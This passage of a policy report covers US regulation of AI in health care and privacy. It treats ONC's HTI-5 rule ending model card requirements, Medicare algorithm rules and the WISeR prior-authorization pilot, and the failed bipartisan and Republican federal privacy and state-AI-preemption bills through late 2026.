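ONC's final rule took effect on March 11, 2024, and its requirements for predictive tools began in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order that month, but this did not affect the requirements. ONC had proposed the rule six months before Biden signed the order, and ONC's authority to certify software came from Congress.

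### The repeal of the disclosure duty

To remove the duties, the Trump administration had to write another rule, HTI-5, and ask for public comment. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the December 2025 proposal, would remove 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions would end the model card requirement. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the changes would affect nearly 70 percent of the criteria.

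Most people who commented on the model card wanted to keep it. The California Department of Justice (2026) called its removal "a step backwards for accountability, transparency, and explainability".

ONC released a much narrower final rule on October 26, 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reported that it removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. ONC kept 20 criteria that it had planned to drop, but the rule still ends both AI requirements, the model card and the risk management duty, on December 28, 2026, just short of two years after they began.

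Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on medical AI, summarizes ONC's reasons, which were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules were a better place to address algorithm safety.

ONC is probably right about clinicians, since a doctor on a night shift has little time to read about a model's training data. But some commenters replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. How often doctors open the cards is a poor measure of their value to those staff.

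The department's savings estimate of $1.55 billion is the present value of savings of only $108.1 million a year, continuing forever. Dividing the yearly figure by the 7 percent discount rate gives about $1.54 billion, close to the published total. The estimate covers every change in the rule, so ending the AI duties alone must save less.

ONC's argument about other rules is the weakest. The FDA does not review many of the predictive tools in health records, partly because a 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors. The other main protection is a rule against discrimination, which the department finalized in 2024. It requires hospitals and other health care providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination caused by the tools they use. It does not help with a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone. It also applies to the hospital rather than the software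 developer, so hospitals will keep this duty while losing their right to some of the information they need to meet it. They can still demand that information in their contracts, although a small hospital has less bargaining power than a large chain.

In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it wants to rebuild certification around modern ways for programs to exchange health data. It expects this to increase competition and make room for new AI products. That could give hospitals more tools to choose from, but they will have less information for comparing them.

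### Algorithms that deny care

Health and Human Services can also influence AI through what Medicare pays for. Many older Americans get Medicare coverage through private insurers, in plans called Medicare Advantage. These insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, and some use algorithms to help them decide. A department rule that took effect on January 1, 2024 requires them to consider each patient's circumstances. For example, an insurer cannot stop paying for a nursing home stay solely because an algorithm predicted the patient would need two weeks there.

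The rule still allows insurers to use algorithms. This makes the rule hard to enforce, because an employee can approve an algorithm's recommendation after barely looking at the patient's file. Tripathi said audits would begin in 2024. The Biden administration proposed further limits on insurers' use of AI in November 2024, but the Trump administration left them out of the final version in April 2025.

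The government itself has since started using AI to review requests for care. In 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which private companies use AI to help decide whether traditional Medicare should cover certain treatments. The companies earn part of their pay from the savings when requests are denied. The Medicare Advantage rule applies only to private plans, so it does not cover the pilot.

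The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of the pilot. According to Nonalgorithmic, the records show that in the first three months the government sent compliance demands to four of the six companies, without announcing it publicly, over problems that included late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the share rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved about 58 percent of the requests that the AI had not. These were not necessarily all errors by the AI, since it may have referred difficult cases to a person. But without the clinicians' review, many more patients would have had to go without treatment, pay for it themselves or appeal.

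## The privacy law that both parties asked for

Medicare's limits on algorithms apply only to certain insurers. No federal agency had similar power over personal data in general, and both Rodgers and Pallone wanted Congress to fill that gap before writing rules for AI.

Developers train large AI models on enormous amounts of text and images. They mostly copy this data from the internet, and it has often included personal information, according to the staff memo from the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Federal law protects some kinds of data, such as medical records held by hospitals and data about children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models built from users' pictures, but that case depended on the company having misled its users. The FTC began work on a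 general rule about commercial data collection in 2022 but never finished it. An executive order could not create such a rule.

The two parties had different reasons for wanting a law. The Republican memo mainly criticized a patchwork of state rules, which it said confused consumers, left gaps in their protection, burdened businesses and held back AI developers. Pallone was more concerned with what companies did with data. He called privacy legislation the "bedrock of any AI regulation" and wanted it to require data minimization, which means that a company may collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and algorithmic accountability, a duty to check automated systems for harms such as discrimination. He cited chatbots that had leaked medical records and AI systems that had discriminated against women applying for jobs. He considered it "wholly insufficient" to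 give people a privacy notice and ask for their consent.

Akin lists two Republicans who joined the call for a federal standard, Gus Bilirakis of Florida and Bill Johnson of Ohio, and four Democrats: Kathy Castor and Darren Soto of Florida, Yvette Clarke of New York and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts.

The witnesses gave both parties some support. Khan said that AI had raised "new concerns" since the European Union passed its general privacy law, because newer models take in massive amounts of personal data. He saw a role for new legislation alongside the technical expertise of agencies like his. He also worried about children, who spend so much time on social media that companies can collect a great deal about them. Tripathi said that the computing power behind AI created new incentives for "data-greedy" developers. More computing power does let a company use more training data. Communications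 Daily, which reported these answers, does not mention either official endorsing a particular bill.

### What data minimization would change

Rodgers and Pallone had already written a bill together, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022. It would have let people see, correct, delete and move their data, and required companies to get consent before using sensitive data. Companies could have collected only what was reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the person had requested, or to serve a purpose listed in the bill.

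The 2022 bill would probably have stopped a social network from training a general-purpose chatbot on posts that members shared only with friends. Members had asked for a way to talk to their friends, and a chatbot for sale to other companies is not necessary for that. The network could still have used the posts to improve its own service, for example by training a spam filter.

The bill would have done much less to restrict an outside developer that scraped the public profiles. It exempted most information that people had lawfully made available to the general public, including on websites anyone could join. The exemption didn't apply to biometric information, so the bill would still have covered a company that turned profile pictures into face recognition data. Since developers of large models rely mostly on the public internet, the bill would have exempted much of their training data.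 It would have had more effect on companies that already held private data and wanted to use it in a new way.

The 2022 bill also covered the use of AI. It barred companies from using personal data in ways that discriminated, and required large companies to assess algorithms that posed a serious risk of harm.

### Two bipartisan bills that failed

The committee approved the bill 53–2 in July 2022, with California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán voting against it. California had the strongest state privacy law, and the federal bill would have preempted, or displaced, most of it. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, did not bring the bill to a vote. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. The bill would have let people sue companies only under certain conditions, and not until two years after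 it took effect. K&L Gates' *Is America Finally Getting a National Data Privacy Law?* (2026) attributes the bill's failure to disputes over the same two issues, preemption and private lawsuits.

Rodgers tried again in April 2024, four months after the AI hearing, this time with Cantwell. Their American Privacy Rights Act kept the strict limit on data collection and a limited right to sue. A subcommittee approved a draft in May. In June, a new version dropped the civil rights and algorithm provisions. Civil rights groups withdrew their support as a result, and Republican leaders in the House still did not back the bill. Rodgers canceled the full committee's vote minutes before it was due. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a Senate hearing in July described the bill as "seemingly squashed". Rodgers left Congress in January 2025.

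### The Republican bill of 2026

Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the new chairman, set up an all-Republican working group on privacy in February 2025. Its leader, John Joyce of Pennsylvania, introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. ITIF, a technology policy think tank that favors preemption, found in *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) that the bill shared many consumer rights with the two earlier bills. The table shows where the three bills differed.

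| | 2022 bill | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on data collection | What a specific product or service needs | What a specific product or service needs | What the company's disclosed purposes need |
| Algorithms | Assessments of risky systems | No new duties in the last draft | Right to opt out of profiling for decisions with legal effects |
| Private lawsuits | Limited | Limited | None |
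| State privacy laws | Displaced, with exceptions | Displaced, with exceptions | Displaced |
| Furthest stage reached | Approved by committee | Approved by subcommittee | Subcommittee hearing |

The first row matters most for AI. Under the 2026 bill, the social network could probably train its chatbot on users' posts if its privacy policy disclosed this, although it would need consent for sensitive data. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told a subcommittee hearing on June 3 that each soccer team her son joins requires her to download an app, and that she cannot get the schedule without accepting the app's terms. She asked whether she is supposed to tell her son "he can't play soccer" because she does not want her data used to train AI.

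Some Republicans had doubts about consent too. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reported that Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to ask people before sharing their data, instead of making them opt out. Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted he often scrolls through privacy policies and automatically clicks "yes". His experience supports Pallone's 2023 argument that notice and consent do little to protect people.

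### Whether federal law should replace state law

The strongest argument for a single national law is that companies sell across state lines while most states have no general privacy law. Bilirakis said at the June hearing that whether Americans' data is protected depends entirely on where they live (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*). Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, counted 22 states with comprehensive laws, compared with one in force when the committee approved its 2022 bill.

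Goodloe added that 21 of the 22 laws had the same basic structure. Their similarity makes them a useful model for Congress but weakens the complaint about a patchwork, because a company that complies with one has done much of the work for the others. Her stronger argument was that legislatures had since changed the laws in at least 30 ways, so they were becoming less alike.

Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said that differing state laws could cost the economy $1 trillion, including $200 billion for small businesses. Those figures match a 2022 ITIF estimate, which covered ten years and assumed all 50 states would pass their own laws. Guthrie argued that privacy rules affect any family shop that takes credit cards, but Kentucky's law, which he called the model for the bill, covers few such shops. It generally applies only to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000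 residents, or 25,000 if they earn most of their revenue from selling it.

Opponents objected mainly to replacing strong state laws with a weaker federal one. Pallone said the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and end a California system that lets residents delete their data from all data brokers in one step. He also warned that it would keep states from responding to new harms from AI. The bill would displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions, which could include laws well beyond privacy. *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026) listed hundreds of laws that EPIC believed were at risk, including some on robocalls and civil rights.

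Fitzgerald considered the bill worse than no federal law. That view is easier to defend for Californians than for people in the 28 states without a general privacy law, who would gain the right to see and delete their personal data. Congress could avoid this trade-off by setting a national minimum and letting states go further, as it did for medical records. Businesses would then still have to follow different rules in different states, which they want the law to end.

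The dispute over private lawsuits is related, because a right has little value if nobody enforces it. The 2026 bill leaves enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. They would have to give a company at least 45 days to fix a violation before acting, according to Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill*. Fitzgerald said these officials do not take on individual cases, so a person would have no recourse if a company ignored their deletion request. ITIF argued that private suits would bring many baseless claims and discourage new products.

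Experience with biometric data supports both sides. Illinois lets people sue over it, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who won $1.4 billion from Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2024. Public enforcement can work against a large company, but only if an official chooses to bring the case.

### The attempts to suspend state AI laws

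In May 2025, the committee's Republicans went further than they had on privacy by adding a provision to a large budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems. The committee approved its part of the bill 30–24 on May 14. A week later, at a subcommittee hearing on AI regulation, Republicans attacked the EU's AI Act and stressed the need to stay ahead of China, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2025). The House passed the budget bill the next day, 215–214.

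Senators tried to save the provision by tying it to federal broadband money and then by shortening it to five years, but on July 1 they voted 99–1 to remove it. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general had opposed it. Its supporters could cite more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures that year, although most never became law. The provision's main weakness was that it would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Even the SECURE Data Act would give people some rights in exchange for those it displaced.

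Republican leaders failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill that December. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Those laws remained in force unless a court blocked them.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a bipartisan draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban on state laws was shorter and narrower than the one proposed in 2025 and came with federal duties, but a safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In July, House members introduced a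 separate bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17.

### Privacy bills at the end of 2026

Congress has had more success with narrow privacy laws. *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), by Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy services, cites a count of 49 federal privacy proposals since January 2025, two of which had become law. One, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, covers intimate images published without consent, including ones made with AI. The other, the Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act, limits the sale of mortgage applicants' details. Neither sets general limits on the data companies can use to train AI.

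Almost 40 percent of the proposals concern children or education. In June 2026, leading House members agreed on changes to a children's internet safety bill, with provisions on privacy and data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) reported that an Energy and Commerce subcommittee advanced another bill on September 1 after replacing a ban on children's social media use with a requirement for consent to data use.

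The SECURE Data Act was still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). It will expire in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will take control of the committee in January. In Newsroom America's *EPIC Vows to Be "Your Voice in the Room"* (2026), EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected many new bills and hearings. Pallone said in June that he still wanted a compromise like the earlier ones. Democrats would need some Republican votes to pass one in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.
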